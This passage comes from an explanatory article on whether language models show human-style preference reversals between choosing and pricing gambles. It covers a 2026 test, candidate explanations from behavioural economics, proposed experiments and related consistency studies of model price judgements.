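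Most of the improvement came from steadier answers. The part of the disagreement rate above the minimum, which matching the same answers differently would have removed, fell by about three quarters, from 14.2 points to 3.6. This part is zero for any pair where the model always makes the same choice or always prices the same bet higher. At 3.6 points, the model therefore gave nearly the same answer on every call in at least one of the two tasks for most pairs.

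The minimum fell by only about a fifth, from 34.2% to 27.1%. Part of that drop may reflect steadier answers, because sampling error inflates the minimum more when answers vary. Sampling error doesn't inflate the average of c − v, which fell by 9.3 points, about a third. So choices and prices moved closer together, but a model's answers became consistent within each task faster than they became consistent between choosing and pricing.

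Other tests have found that more reasoning reduces inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues tested whether models' preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial inconsistencies between models' forecasts of logically related events, even in models that reasoned at length.

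The reasoning setting also lengthened the average visible answer on the test pairs in the primary format, from 47.3 tokens (text fragments) to 452.4. Writing out arithmetic that the final answer could draw on might have helped as much as anything else the setting did. But Gemini's visible answers shrank slightly, from 52.1 tokens to 47.9, while Google's usage figures still showed reasoning that didn't appear in the answer. Gemini's disagreement rate fell anyway, so longer visible answers aren't necessary for the improvement.

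Gemini is only one model, however. In the other three, the reasoning level and the length of the visible answer changed together, with answers growing from an average of about 46 tokens to about 587 when each model is weighted equally. The researcher who ran the study suggests separating the two by setting the reasoning level and the permitted answer length independently.

### What the controls rule out

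The models' choices and prices rarely conflicted on the dominance checks. If the models had misread the questions, confused the two bets or given prices unrelated to the gambles, conflicts would have been common there too. The reversals therefore seem specific to pairs in which one bet has the better chance of winning and the other has the bigger prize.

This control cannot completely rule out noise. A one-dollar pricing error will not change the ranking of two bets worth $5 and $3.20, but it could easily change the ranking of two bets worth $5 and $4.80. The test pairs had nearly equal or modestly different expected values, so noise too small to affect the dominance checks could still change the rankings in the test pairs.

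The experimenter showed each bet first equally often. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that earlier work found models' judgements can depend on the order of the options. Balancing the order prevents a habit of picking the first bet from looking like a preference for the P-bet, but the habit can still add to the disagreement between choices and prices. A model that always picked the first bet would choose the P-bet exactly half the time. If it also always priced the dollar bet higher, it would show a 50% rate of standard reversals, even though its choices didn't depend on the merits of either bet. Comparing the choices made under the two orders would show how much position affected them.

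Missing answers could hardly have affected the results. All the planned calls went through, no model refused outright, and the software failed to read only nine answers, or about one in 2,900. The experimenter did not ask again after a malformed answer; doing so could have selected for a particular kind of reply. The experimenter also interleaved the calls to the four providers, so comparisons between models are not distorted by testing them on different days or at different hours.

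The experimenter preregistered the study, recording the plan before the data came in. This makes it harder to try several measures and report the most striking one. That is a concern here because the same answers can give a rate of 48.4%, 38.9% or 34.2%, depending on what one counts.

### Ties between prices

The rule for ties may have made the models look less consistent than they were. If both bets in a pair have an expected value of $8, a risk-neutral model will always price each at $8. The choice task still requires it to pick one, and it might pick the P-bet every time. That would be consistent, because an agent that is indifferent between two options can pick either one any number of times.

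But the score counts every pair of prices as a tie and splits it evenly, so v is 0.5. With c at 1, the disagreement rate and the minimum disagreement are both 50%, and all of the disagreement counts as standard reversals. The result is the same if the model asks $8.00 for one bet and $8.20 for the other, because the 25-cent rule counts those prices as a tie.

Ties in price could matter most at the highest reasoning setting, where a model has more room to calculate expected values and set its prices accordingly. Some of the remaining 30.7% could then come from models that are indifferent between the bets but tend to choose the safer one. Ties can't explain everything, since the models also frequently priced the dollar bet strictly higher after choosing the P-bet. The disagreement rate combines ties with these strict reversals, so only a separate count of ties would show how much each contributes.

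The pairs with unequal expected values offer a cleaner test. If one bet is worth a dollar more than the other, a model that prices by expected value will price it higher, so choosing the other bet would be a clear reversal. A strong result on those pairs would be much harder to explain by indifference.

### Could a stable preference with noisy answers explain it?

The same-side condition that O'Donoghue and colleagues derived for a stable preference with noise has a convenient form in terms of the disagreement rate:

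disagreement rate = 1/2 − (2c − 1)(2v − 1)/2

The disagreement rate is below 50% if c and v are both above one half or both below it, because the two brackets then have the same sign, and above 50% if c and v lie on opposite sides of one half. A stable preference with this kind of noise therefore allows a disagreement rate of at most 50% for a single model and a single pair of bets.

At the lowest reasoning setting, the average rate was 48.4%, just under this limit. Every pair could satisfy the condition only if almost all of them had rates close to 50%, which happens only when the model's choices, its prices or both are split almost evenly between the two bets. The choices and prices could then both favour the same bet nine times out of ten in at most 5% of the combinations of model and pair, or about 14% after a generous allowance for sampling error.

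This seems unlikely, because in some of the pairs one bet has a higher expected value than the other. More likely, a fair number of pairs went over the limit and others stayed well below it. The stable-preference account could still hold if ties were frequent, because ties pull the price share towards one half.

The results at the highest setting are much easier to explain by noise. If a model always chose the P-bet and priced it higher 71% of the time, on every pair, its disagreement rate and its minimum disagreement would both be 29%, close to the measured 30.7% and 27.1%. This model could have a stable preference for the P-bet and merely be noisy when it sets prices.

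Another hypothetical model could reverse completely on 29% of the pairs, always choosing the P-bet and always pricing the dollar bet higher, while its choices and prices agree on the rest. It would have the same two averages as the first model, but no stable preference with symmetric noise could produce its answers. Results for individual pairs would distinguish the two models.

The looser limit for averages doesn't help either, because it allows a gap of up to 50 points and the gaps here were only 29.4 and 20.1. Even a clear failure could mean that the assumption about noise is wrong. The experimenter says a follow-up would need better models of random answers, among other things.

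A single model could also have several rankings of the gambles, some cautious and some bold. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* similarly treats contradictory answers in one model's repeated choices between pairs of options as a possible sign of several rankings, and tries to recover them from the choices. In the gambling test, the choice question might elicit a cautious ranking more often, and the pricing question a bold one. The 2026 study cannot distinguish this from a single ranking that shifts with the question.

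Repeating the experiment with the model assigned a fixed role could narrow the possible explanations. Andrews recommends fixing the role in consistency tests generally, because it is unclear why a model's answers in one role should agree with its answers in another. If a model told to act as one particular gambler still reversed as often, a mixture of very different gamblers would be a less natural explanation for the reversals.

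### How far the result reaches

Ten answers per question are too few to judge individual pairs but enough to estimate the averages. Across 112 combinations, the sampling error of the average disagreement rate is at most about 1.5 points, so the fall from 48.4% to 30.7% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Sampling error also doesn't account for how results might differ on bets outside the experiment. The two bets in each pair were designed, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's were, to make choices and prices conflict, and a model's answers would probably conflict less often on everyday gambles. The 30.7% rate describes how four models behaved on 28 such pairs and is not an estimate of the share of all their judgements that conflict.

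The money was imaginary. Real stakes have made little difference to the overall rate of reversals in people, but it isn't clear what would count as a real stake for a model that can't spend its winnings. A more practical worry is that the word "selling" may have raised the models' prices. Language models learn from human writing, in which sellers often ask for more than a thing is worth, and the dollar bet's large prize leaves more room to overprice it. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided such words with their human participants, and it would be easy to do the same with language models.

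Because every answer came from a separate call, the study didn't test whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation. The experimenter proposes asking all three questions in one session, with the choice first in half of the sessions and the prices first in the rest. The experimenter also suggests using less familiar gambles, in case the models recognised the classic design from their training data.

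The experimenter has released the preregistration, code and a preprint, but describes the paper as very much a work in progress and has asked for criticism of its methods. The paper does not appear to have been peer reviewed. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the test on later models, so there is no independent confirmation of the rates and no evidence on whether newer models reverse less.

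The closest earlier work asked for both kinds of answer but used different gambles. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to change a model's attitude to risk and takes measurements from two kinds of prompt. One tells the model that it has $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble. The other shows two gambles and asks the model to pick one. Both tell the model not to explain its reasoning.

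All of these gambles have the same three possible prizes, $100, $50 and nothing, and differ only in the probabilities. Neither gamble in a choice can be a dollar bet in the usual sense, because neither offers a prize that the other lacks. The model also states a buying price rather than a selling price, and people made far fewer standard reversals when they stated buying prices. The two prompts would be much closer to the 2026 test with pairs that have unequal prizes and a request for the smallest sum the model would accept.

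## Why choosing and pricing could favour different bets

The four models in the 2026 test mostly reversed in the same direction as people, but the test could not show why. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for why people reverse, and some could also apply to language models. Other explanations apply only to models, because they depend on the text a model learned from and how its developer trained it.

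### Prices are in dollars

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971 that people who price a bet start from the amount to win and adjust it downward to allow for the bet's other features. If they adjust too little, they price a bet with a $40 prize much too high, but they can't overprice a bet with a $4 prize by much. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence on the choice.

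Scale compatibility is a more general version of this idea, in which a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize weighs more in pricing than in choosing, whether or not anyone starts from it. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, developed a theory in which the weight of each feature depends on the question. In this theory, people can also give extra weight when choosing to the feature they consider most important, which for gambles may be the chance of winning.

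A simple formula shows how shifting weights can produce a reversal:

score = prize × probability^w

Here w measures how heavily the probability counts. When w is 1, the score is just the expected value. For the opening pair (an 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40), the P-bet has the higher score whenever w is above about 1.11. If a person's w is 1.3 when she chooses, the P-bet scores 3.43 and the dollar bet 2.30, so she picks the P-bet. If her w is 0.8 when she prices, she prices the P-bet at $3.64 and the dollar bet at $6.90. She therefore makes a standard reversal every time, with no randomness in her answers.

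A language model could do something similar. If it is asked for a dollar amount, the dollar figure in the prompt may influence its answer more than the probability does. This is a guess about how models work, but it leads to the same predictions as scale compatibility in people.

The explanation also predicts reversals without probabilities, and Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found them with delayed payments. In one pair, 57% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but many of them put a higher immediate cash value on the later payment, and the reversal rate was 49%. Attitudes to risk alone would not explain this.

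Scale compatibility explains buying prices less well. They are also in dollars, yet the students in the 1971 study overpriced the dollar bets only when selling. Many still reversed their preferences when buying, as the theory predicts, but something about selling seems to add to the effect.

### A sure sum between the two prices

Overpricing is not the only possible cause of a reversal, because people's choices could go in a circle even if every price is accurate. Regret theory, for example, allows this. Tversky and colleagues designed a test to separate the two causes. It goes like this:

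1. A person chooses between the P-bet and the dollar bet.
2. She states a price for each bet.
3. She chooses between each bet and a sure sum that the experimenters fixed in advance.
4. The experimenters select the standard reversals in which the sure sum lies between her two prices.

Suppose someone chooses an 80% chance of $10 (the P-bet) over a 25% chance of $32 (the dollar bet), but prices the P-bet at $7 and the dollar bet at $12. She then chooses between each bet and a sure $9. If these choices match her prices, she will take the dollar bet over $9 and $9 over the P-bet. But she also took the P-bet over the dollar bet, so her choices go in a circle. Any other pair of answers means that at least one price conflicts with her choices. The table shows all four possible pairs, with the results for delayed payments, where the later payment takes the place of the dollar bet.

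| Dollar bet or sure sum? | P-bet or sure sum? | Diagnosis | Delayed-payment reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure sum | sure sum | dollar bet overpriced | 57 (55%) |
| dollar bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 12 (12%) |
| sure sum | P-bet | both | 19 (18%) |
| dollar bet | sure sum | circular choices | 16 (15%) |

For gambles, the test attributed nearly two thirds of the reversals to overpricing the dollar bet alone and no more than 10% to circular choices. The rest involved underpricing the P-bet. This fits well with scale compatibility, which predicts the largest pricing error for the bet with the larger prize.

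The test has two weaknesses, however. It excludes every reversal in which the sure sum falls outside the two prices, which left only 104 of 296 reversals for delayed payments and slightly more than half for gambles. It also cannot detect an overpriced P-bet. Suppose a person's choices against sure sums imply that she values the P-bet at $7 and the dollar bet at $7.50, although she picks the P-bet when she has to choose between them. She prices the P-bet at $8 and the dollar bet at $14. With a sure sum of $9, she takes the money over either bet, and the test correctly classifies this as overpricing of the dollar bet. But it misses that she also overpriced the P-bet by $1, and that her choices would have been circular if the sure sum had been $7.25.

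Inferring each value from many choices avoids both problems. In the Warwick experiment with gambles, most reversals disappeared when Loomes and Pogrebna replaced stated values with inferred ones, so overpricing looks like the main cause of reversals with gambles. A later experiment used the same approach for delayed payments, with 102 people who answered every question four times. Stated values produced 47 standard reversals and one opposite reversal, while inferred values produced 38 standard reversals and two opposite ones. Circular choices therefore seem to matter much more for delays than the 15% in the table suggests.

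### Putting the test to a model

Nobody appears to have run this diagnostic on a language model as of early October 2026. It would take only two more questions per pair of bets than the 2026 test used. Using a model also removes one of the diagnostic's weaknesses, because separate calls share no memory, so the experimenter can collect the prices first and then pick a sum between them.

Suppose that the model is asked each question about the same pair of bets thirty times. It chooses the P-bet over the dollar bet 27 times, gives median prices of $7 for the P-bet and $12 for the dollar bet, and takes $9 over the P-bet 29 times. If it also takes $9 over the dollar bet in 26 of the 30 calls, it has overpriced the dollar bet. If it instead takes the dollar bet over $9 in 24 of them, its majority choices form a cycle, with the P-bet chosen over the dollar bet, the dollar bet over $9, and $9 over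 the P-bet.

A circle in the majority choices can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose a third of the calls rank the P-bet first, then the dollar bet, then the $9. Another third rank the dollar bet first, then the $9, then the P-bet, and the rest rank the $9 first, then the P-bet, then the dollar bet. The P-bet then beats the dollar bet, the dollar bet beats the $9, and the $9 beats the P-bet, each in two thirds of the calls.

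A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so with any fixed mixture of such rankings, the three shares add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to 27/30 + 24/30 + 29/30, or about 2.67. No fixed mixture could produce that total, although a mixture that changed from question to question could.

### Stating a probability instead of a price

If answering in dollars makes people give more weight to dollar prizes, this effect should disappear when they answer in another unit. Collins and James tested this with 60 people, who each made 90 decisions, one of which counted for real money. The cleanest comparison is between a 70% chance of $12 and a 25% chance of $40. Participants stated a selling price for each bet under the usual Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. In a different task, they stated what chance of winning $80 they would accept in exchange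 for the bet, and a random draw then determined the chance on offer.

| How people valued the same two bets | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price in dollars | 48.3% | 6.7% |
| Chance of winning $80 | 21.7% | 15.0% |

Across all five pairs in the $80 task, the two kinds of reversal were about equally common, at 15.7% and 16.0%. People still contradicted themselves, but no longer mainly in the usual direction.

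In the paper's main comparison, standard reversals fell further, from 45.0% with money answers to 17.0% with probability answers, while opposite reversals rose from 2.7% to 10.3%. In the probability version, people received cash and stated what chance of winning $12 or $40 they would accept instead. The researchers built the gambles for the choice task from these answers, so the two formats used different bets. Four of the five pairs could also produce only standard reversals, and the fifth only opposite ones. On those four pairs, standard reversals fell less, from about 43% to 21%, but still by about half.

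Collins and James also fitted a model in which each person has one utility function and answers with random error. When people answered with probabilities, the model predicted 23% standard and 10% opposite reversals, fairly close to the observed 17% and 10%. When people answered with money, it predicted about 20% of each, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. Random error could therefore explain most of the reversals that remain when people state probabilities, but not the excess of standard reversals when they state prices.

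Fewer reversals did not mean better judgement, because people broke dominance rules more often when they answered in probabilities than when they stated prices. In the $80 task, 34% of answers set the chance of winning $80 higher than the bet's chance of winning its smaller prize, which makes no sense for anyone who prefers more money. The probability answers may have agreed with the choices partly because both tasks led to similar mistakes. The same could be true of a model that stopped reversing when it answered in probabilities, so the experimenter should include dominance checks in that format too.

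### Bets that are hard to compare with money

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, derive reversals from a different source. They assume that a person has stable preferences but sees only a noisy signal of which of two options is better. The signal is clearer when the options differ a lot in value and when they resemble each other in their details. The ease of a comparison depends on this ratio:

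difference in expected utility ÷ dissimilarity

The dissimilarity of two gambles is the average gap in utility between their outcomes when each gamble's outcomes are lined up from worst to best. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other and 0 when they are equally good.

One of their examples pairs a P-bet, a 94% chance of $4.75, with a dollar bet, a 19% chance of $23.50. Both have an expected value of about $4.47. Suppose a risk-neutral person compares each bet with a sure $3, which is about $1.47 less than either bet is worth. The P-bet usually pays $1.75 more than the sure sum and occasionally $3 less, so the average gap is $1.83. Dividing the difference in value by this gap gives a ratio of 0.80. The dollar bet usually pays $3 less but sometimes $20.50 more, so its average gap is $6.33 and its ratio is 0.23. She can easily see that the P-bet is worth more than $3, but the dollar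 bet is much harder to judge.

In the experiments this theory describes, people value a bet by comparing it with each sum in a list. Someone who has no idea where a bet belongs in the list will, on average, place it in the middle. If the sums run from zero to the bet's prize, the middle is $11.75 for the dollar bet and about $2.38 for the P-bet. Noise in the comparisons therefore raises the dollar bet's price well above $4.47, while the P-bet's price stays close to its true value or drops a little. A direct choice between the two bets involves no list, so noise doesn't move either bet's value towards the middle of one, and a cautious person still picks the P-bet more often than not.

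If people instead state the chance of winning $24 that would be as good as each bet, the dollar bet becomes easy to judge because it closely resembles the gambles in the list. The P-bet becomes the harder one to judge, and its valuation moves up towards the middle.

Shubatt and Yang first checked that their ratio measures difficulty. In existing data on nearly 10,000 choices between lotteries, people who faced the same problem twice changed their answer about 16% of the time on the easiest problems and nearly 30% of the time on the hardest. They then ran reversal experiments with gambles and with delayed payments. In both, people reversed when they stated money values, but the aggregate reversals disappeared when they valued gambles as probabilities and delayed payments as lengths of time.

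These results support the theory but don't favour it over scale compatibility, which also predicts that reversals will shrink when the answer is no longer in dollars. The theory also fits the 2026 test less directly, because the models named a price instead of comparing the bets with a list of sums. It would need an assumption about the range of prices that a model treats as plausible, such as everything from zero to the prize. But disagreement fell when the models reasoned more, which fits the theory because a model that works out the expected value should find the comparison easier.

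### Recognising the experiment or imitating people

Preference reversals are well known, so a model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. A model might recognise the two bets as a classic experiment and give the answers people usually give. In the 2026 test, though, each pricing call showed only one bet. A model would have had to recognise the experiment from a single gamble and a request for a selling price, then raise the price if the gamble was a long shot. Recognition could also reduce reversals, since a model that recognises the experiment might avoid the standard mistake.

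A model could reproduce human preference reversals by imitation, without having memorized the experiment. Human writing contains many cautious choices and many hopeful asking prices. A model that learned to continue such text could choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one, even with bets that nobody has written about.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested how readily models copy reported human behaviour, running OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B hundreds of times each. In one study, the models were told that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other and a safe payment in a single currency. When the safe payment was also 10 units, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of runs. When it was only 5 units, following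 that preference halved the expected payoff, but the models still did so in 17% of runs.

A second study described choices that revealed no preference for either currency, such as people taking 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone who considers the two equal would do. The models followed these choices about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o wrongly inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every reply.

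The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. When the researchers described an experiment in which people were loss averse, Qwen weighed losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains. When they described people who sought out gains, Qwen weighed losses about 0.93 times as heavily. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference. GPT-4o changed in the same direction but by less.

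Finally, the researchers showed the models abstracts from real reviews of research on loss aversion. With no abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. The ratio was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. GPT-4o copied the strong loss aversion even though the abstract presented it as a bias. However, the prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may explain some of the copying.

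This is suggestive evidence that a model could reproduce preference reversals even if every account in its training data described them as mistakes. But the human behaviour was in the prompt, where it can affect an answer far more directly than training data can. None of the studies tested reversals, and both models date from 2024, about two years before the models in the reversal test.

The currency studies suggest that reversals caused by imitation should become less common as the difference between the two bets' expected values grows, because copying people became less common in those studies as it grew more expensive.

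### Training on human feedback

Developers also train models on human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, conjecture that this makes models answer questions about preferences more like people do. They asked twelve models sixteen questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six were about preferences, such as whether to take a sure gain or gamble for a larger one. The other ten were about beliefs and had correct answers.

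Newer and larger models gave more humanlike answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models gave less humanlike and more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

The conjecture about feedback remains untested. The newer models also had more training data and different designs, and any of these differences could have made their answers more human. A direct test would be to ask a model the choice and pricing questions before and after its feedback training, which is possible when developers release both versions. If feedback is responsible, the reversals should be rare before this training and common after it.

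The newest models in this study, GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, are also old, all from 2024, so the trend across model generations may not have continued. None of the questions above compared a choice with a price. A short instruction to think as a rational investor and maximise expected utility made the answers somewhat more rational, so at least part of the human-like pattern depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

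### Calculating a price but choosing with caution

The contrast between preferences and beliefs suggests another explanation. A model might treat pricing as a calculation and choosing as a matter of taste or sensible advice. This predicts that the model would price each bet at its expected value but choose the safer one. Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis.

With the opening pair, such a model would state prices of $3.56 and $4.44 and choose the P-bet, which is a standard reversal. The outcome for other pairs depends on which bet has the higher expected value:

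| Pair | Choice share (c) | Price share (v) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet has the higher expected value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal expected values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dollar bet somewhat higher | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dollar bet so much higher that the model chooses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this hypothesis, the model's prices for two bets of equal expected value tie or differ only by small random errors, so v is 0.5 and c − v can't be more than 0.5. Scale compatibility and imitation both predict that the dollar bet gets the higher price on these pairs too, so v would be close to 0 and c − v could be close to 1. An average c − v clearly above 0.5 on these pairs would rule out this hypothesis as the whole explanation.

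The hypothesis also predicts that reversals become more common as the dollar bet improves, until it is good enough for a cautious model to choose it. Suppose the P-bet is an 80% chance of $10 and the model chooses as if its utility for money were the square root. The model would choose a dollar bet with a 25% chance of winning only if the prize were more than $102.40. With any prize between $32 and $102.40, the model would reverse every time, even when the dollar bet paid three times as much as the P-bet on average. Imitation predicts the opposite trend, if models copy people less when doing so means giving up more money on average.

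The individual prices from the 2026 test could show how the models set their prices, but the average rates can't, because they combine pairs for which the hypothesis makes different predictions. If most of the individual prices match the expected values to within a few cents, the models were probably calculating. Prices well above expected value on the dollar bets would point to scale compatibility or imitation instead.

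A single model may also calculate on some calls and default to a cautious answer on others, and how often it does each may depend on whether it is asked to choose or to price. Where a model shows its working, an experimenter could sort the calls by strategy and compare the choices and prices within each group. If the mix of strategies causes the reversals, most of the disagreement between choices and prices should disappear within the groups. If it remained, the result would be hard to interpret, because the visible working may not reflect what determined the answer.

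### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A good first experiment would be to ask a model for probabilities instead of prices. In separate calls, the experimenter could ask what chance of winning $40 would be exactly as good as each bet. For an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, a model that calculates expected values would answer 20% both times. Its answers would tie, as its prices do, and the disagreement rate would not change. By contrast, scale compatibility and comparison difficulty both predict that standard reversals would become less common.

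One way to tell these two explanations apart would be to ask the model what prize, won with a 25% chance, would be as good as each bet. The answer is again in dollars, so scale compatibility predicts that the P-bet's small prize will lower its valuation and the reversals will persist. But the dollar bet is now trivial to value, because it already offers a 25% chance of $32. According to Shubatt and Yang, the distortion should therefore be in the P-bet's value. If the model picks from a list of prizes between $0 and $100, that value should move up towards $50, and the standard reversals should disappear.

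To test whether language models reverse their preferences because they recognise a famous experiment, an experimenter could present the bets as sales leads, crop yields or hours of computing time, while keeping the probabilities and the ratio between the prizes the same. If recognition is the cause, the reversals should become much rarer.

Changing the setting could also change the units, which would make the result harder to interpret. When the prizes are hours of computing time, a model could state each bet's value in hours or in dollars. Scale compatibility predicts more reversals when the answer is in hours, because the prize and the answer then share a unit. A model that only recognises the classic experiment should rarely reverse its preferences in either case, since neither looks like the original.

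## Other tests that ask a model for the same value in two ways

Researchers have also asked language models to value flights, hotel rooms, tasks and written answers in two ways, and the two valuations often conflict too. None of these tests repeats the choice-and-pricing design exactly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) came closest in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where they asked six models how much a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

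They were concerned with travel and shopping assistants, which can ask a model how much their user would pay for various options, build a utility function from the answers and then act on it. This works only if the answers are consistent with each other.

### Two questions about one user

Every prompt included a short statement from an imaginary user, such as one who mainly wants a low nightly price but might still care about a major difference in quality, so the models were judging that user's preferences rather than their own.

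In the maximum-price question, the model sees one item with no listed price, such as a five-star hotel room, and states the most the user would pay for it. In the price-change question, the model sees two offers, each an item with a listed price, and states how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to find both equally good. A positive answer means that the second offer is better at its listed price and could cost more, while a negative answer means that it would have to become cheaper.

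To connect the two questions, Ford and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility:

U(offer) = U(item) − price

U(item) is the item's value to the user in dollars, and each dollar she pays lowers her utility by one dollar. If buying nothing has a utility of zero, she would pay any price up to U(item), so U(item) is the correct answer to the maximum-price question.

Now suppose the price-change question compares item x at price p with item y at price q. The correct answer, r, makes the two offers equally good:

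U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Each bracket is the value left after the user pays. U(x) and U(y) are also the answers to two maximum-price questions, so those answers and the listed prices determine what r must be.

In an invented example, a three-star hotel room costs $120 a night and a five-star room costs $200. In separate calls, a model estimates that the user would pay at most $150 for the three-star room and $260 for the five-star room. The three-star room is then worth $30 more to her than its price, and the five-star room $60 more. The model should therefore answer the price-change question with +$30, because at $230 the five-star room would also be worth $30 more to her than its price.

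If the model answers +$10 instead, the two methods differ by $20, but the five-star room is worth more under both. If it answers −$20, the five-star room is worth more under separate pricing but less under direct comparison, which is the hotel equivalent of a preference reversal between gambles.

### Two local checks and a joint test

Ford and colleagues compared the direct answer with the two separate prices for 48 pairs of offers per model. They also ran a check that uses only price-change questions. If a four-star room is added to the example, a model might answer +$25 when comparing the three-star room with the four-star room, and +$15 when comparing the four-star room with the five-star room. To pass, it must answer +$40 when comparing the three-star room with the five-star room directly. The four-star room's leftover value is added in one step and subtracted in the other, so it cancels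 out. A model could pass this check and still fail the comparison with separate prices.

The joint test fits one dollar value per item to all of the model's average answers at once, then measures the root-mean-square error that remains. It doesn't assume anything about how stars, floor space or travel time affect an item's value, so a poor fit can't come from a wrong formula for those features.

In the invented example with an answer of −$20, the best fit puts the three-star room at $166.67 and the five-star room at $243.33. A conflict of $50 therefore produces a fitting error of only $16.67 on each of the three answers.

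Random variation produces some error even when a model is consistent. The researchers therefore simulated 2,000 sets of answers from the best-fitting utility, with as much variation from call to call as the real answers had. A model fails the test if its real error is larger than nearly all of the simulated errors.

### How the six models did

The items were 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, each room at three different prices. Three user statements for each kind of item gave nine groups of answers to test per model. The researchers asked each model 300 questions 15 times each, always in a fresh call, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. Because running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, they used a stricter threshold for each test.

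Five of the six models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The next table gives the average error left after fitting the best single utility, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $16.90 (4.6%) | $38.30 (1.6%) | $109.20 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.70 (2.1%) | $47.50 (2.0%) | $104.00 (18.9%) |
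| GPT-5.5 | $14.60 (4.0%) | $51.70 (2.2%) | $105.70 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $10.90 (3.0%) | $73.90 (3.2%) | $127.60 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18.10 (4.9%) | $142.30 (6.1%) | $198.00 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18.40 (5.0%) | $65.30 (2.8%) | $247.20 (44.9%) |

The hotel errors are much larger, but the design may explain part of the difference. The fit could adjust 19 values to match 38 average answers for each flight group, but only three values to match 23 answers for each hotel group, so it could match conflicting hotel answers far less closely.

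The local checks show where the answers disagreed. In the next table, two estimates conflict if they differ by more than sampling error. They count as a reversal only if they also favour different offers, each by more than sampling error.

| Model | Direct against chain: conflicts (of 96) | Reversals | Direct against separate prices: conflicts (of 48) | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (69%) | 4 | 41 (85%) | 6 |
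| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53%) | 1 | 37 (77%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (39%) | 0 | 40 (83%) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (40%) | 0 | 31 (65%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55%) | 2 | 42 (88%) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6%) | 0 | 20 (42%) | 1 |

A perfectly consistent model would show a conflict about 5% of the time by chance, so Qwen's six conflicts with chains are not evidence of inconsistency. But Qwen had the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes a real conflict harder to detect. A low count of conflicts can therefore result from noisy answers rather than consistent ones. For one apartment user, for example, Qwen passed the joint test with an error of $67, while GPT-5.5 failed with an error of $35.

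Across all six models, the direct comparison and the separate prices gave reversals in 19 of 288 comparisons, or about 7%. Twelve of the reversals involved flights, six involved apartments and one involved hotels, although the hotel errors were the largest. The hotel offers may have differed so much in value that even a big error usually didn't change which one ranked higher.

In a separate check, the researchers split four changes, two in apartment size and two in flight time, into chains of up to 16 small steps. For every model, the average gap between the direct answer and the chain was larger with 16 steps than with two. For GPT-OSS 120B, it grew from about 8% of the average price to 36%. Small errors in the same direction, such as always rounding up, would add up in this way, but four changes are too few to establish a general rule.

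### How close this comes to the gambling test

Like the test with P-bets and dollar bets, this one compares a model's side-by-side judgement of two options with the price it gives each one separately, and collects these answers in separate calls. It doesn't use gambles, so conflicts between the judgement and the prices can't come from how the model weighs probabilities.

It also never asks the model to choose. A model could answer that the five-star room would have to be $20 cheaper and still pick that room when asked which one the user should book. The maximum-price question asks for a buying price rather than a selling price.

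The 7% rate and the 31% to 48% disagreement on gambles measure different things. The rate for gambles comes from pairing single answers at random, so it includes conflicts caused by chance variation. The 7% rate counts conflicts between averages. The gambles were also designed to provoke reversals, unlike the flights and apartments.

Because the test compares averages, random errors that average to zero cannot explain the conflicts. Scale compatibility doesn't easily explain them either, since both answers are in dollars. One possible cause is that only the price-change question shows listed prices, which may influence the model's answer. An experimenter could check this by mentioning a price in both questions.

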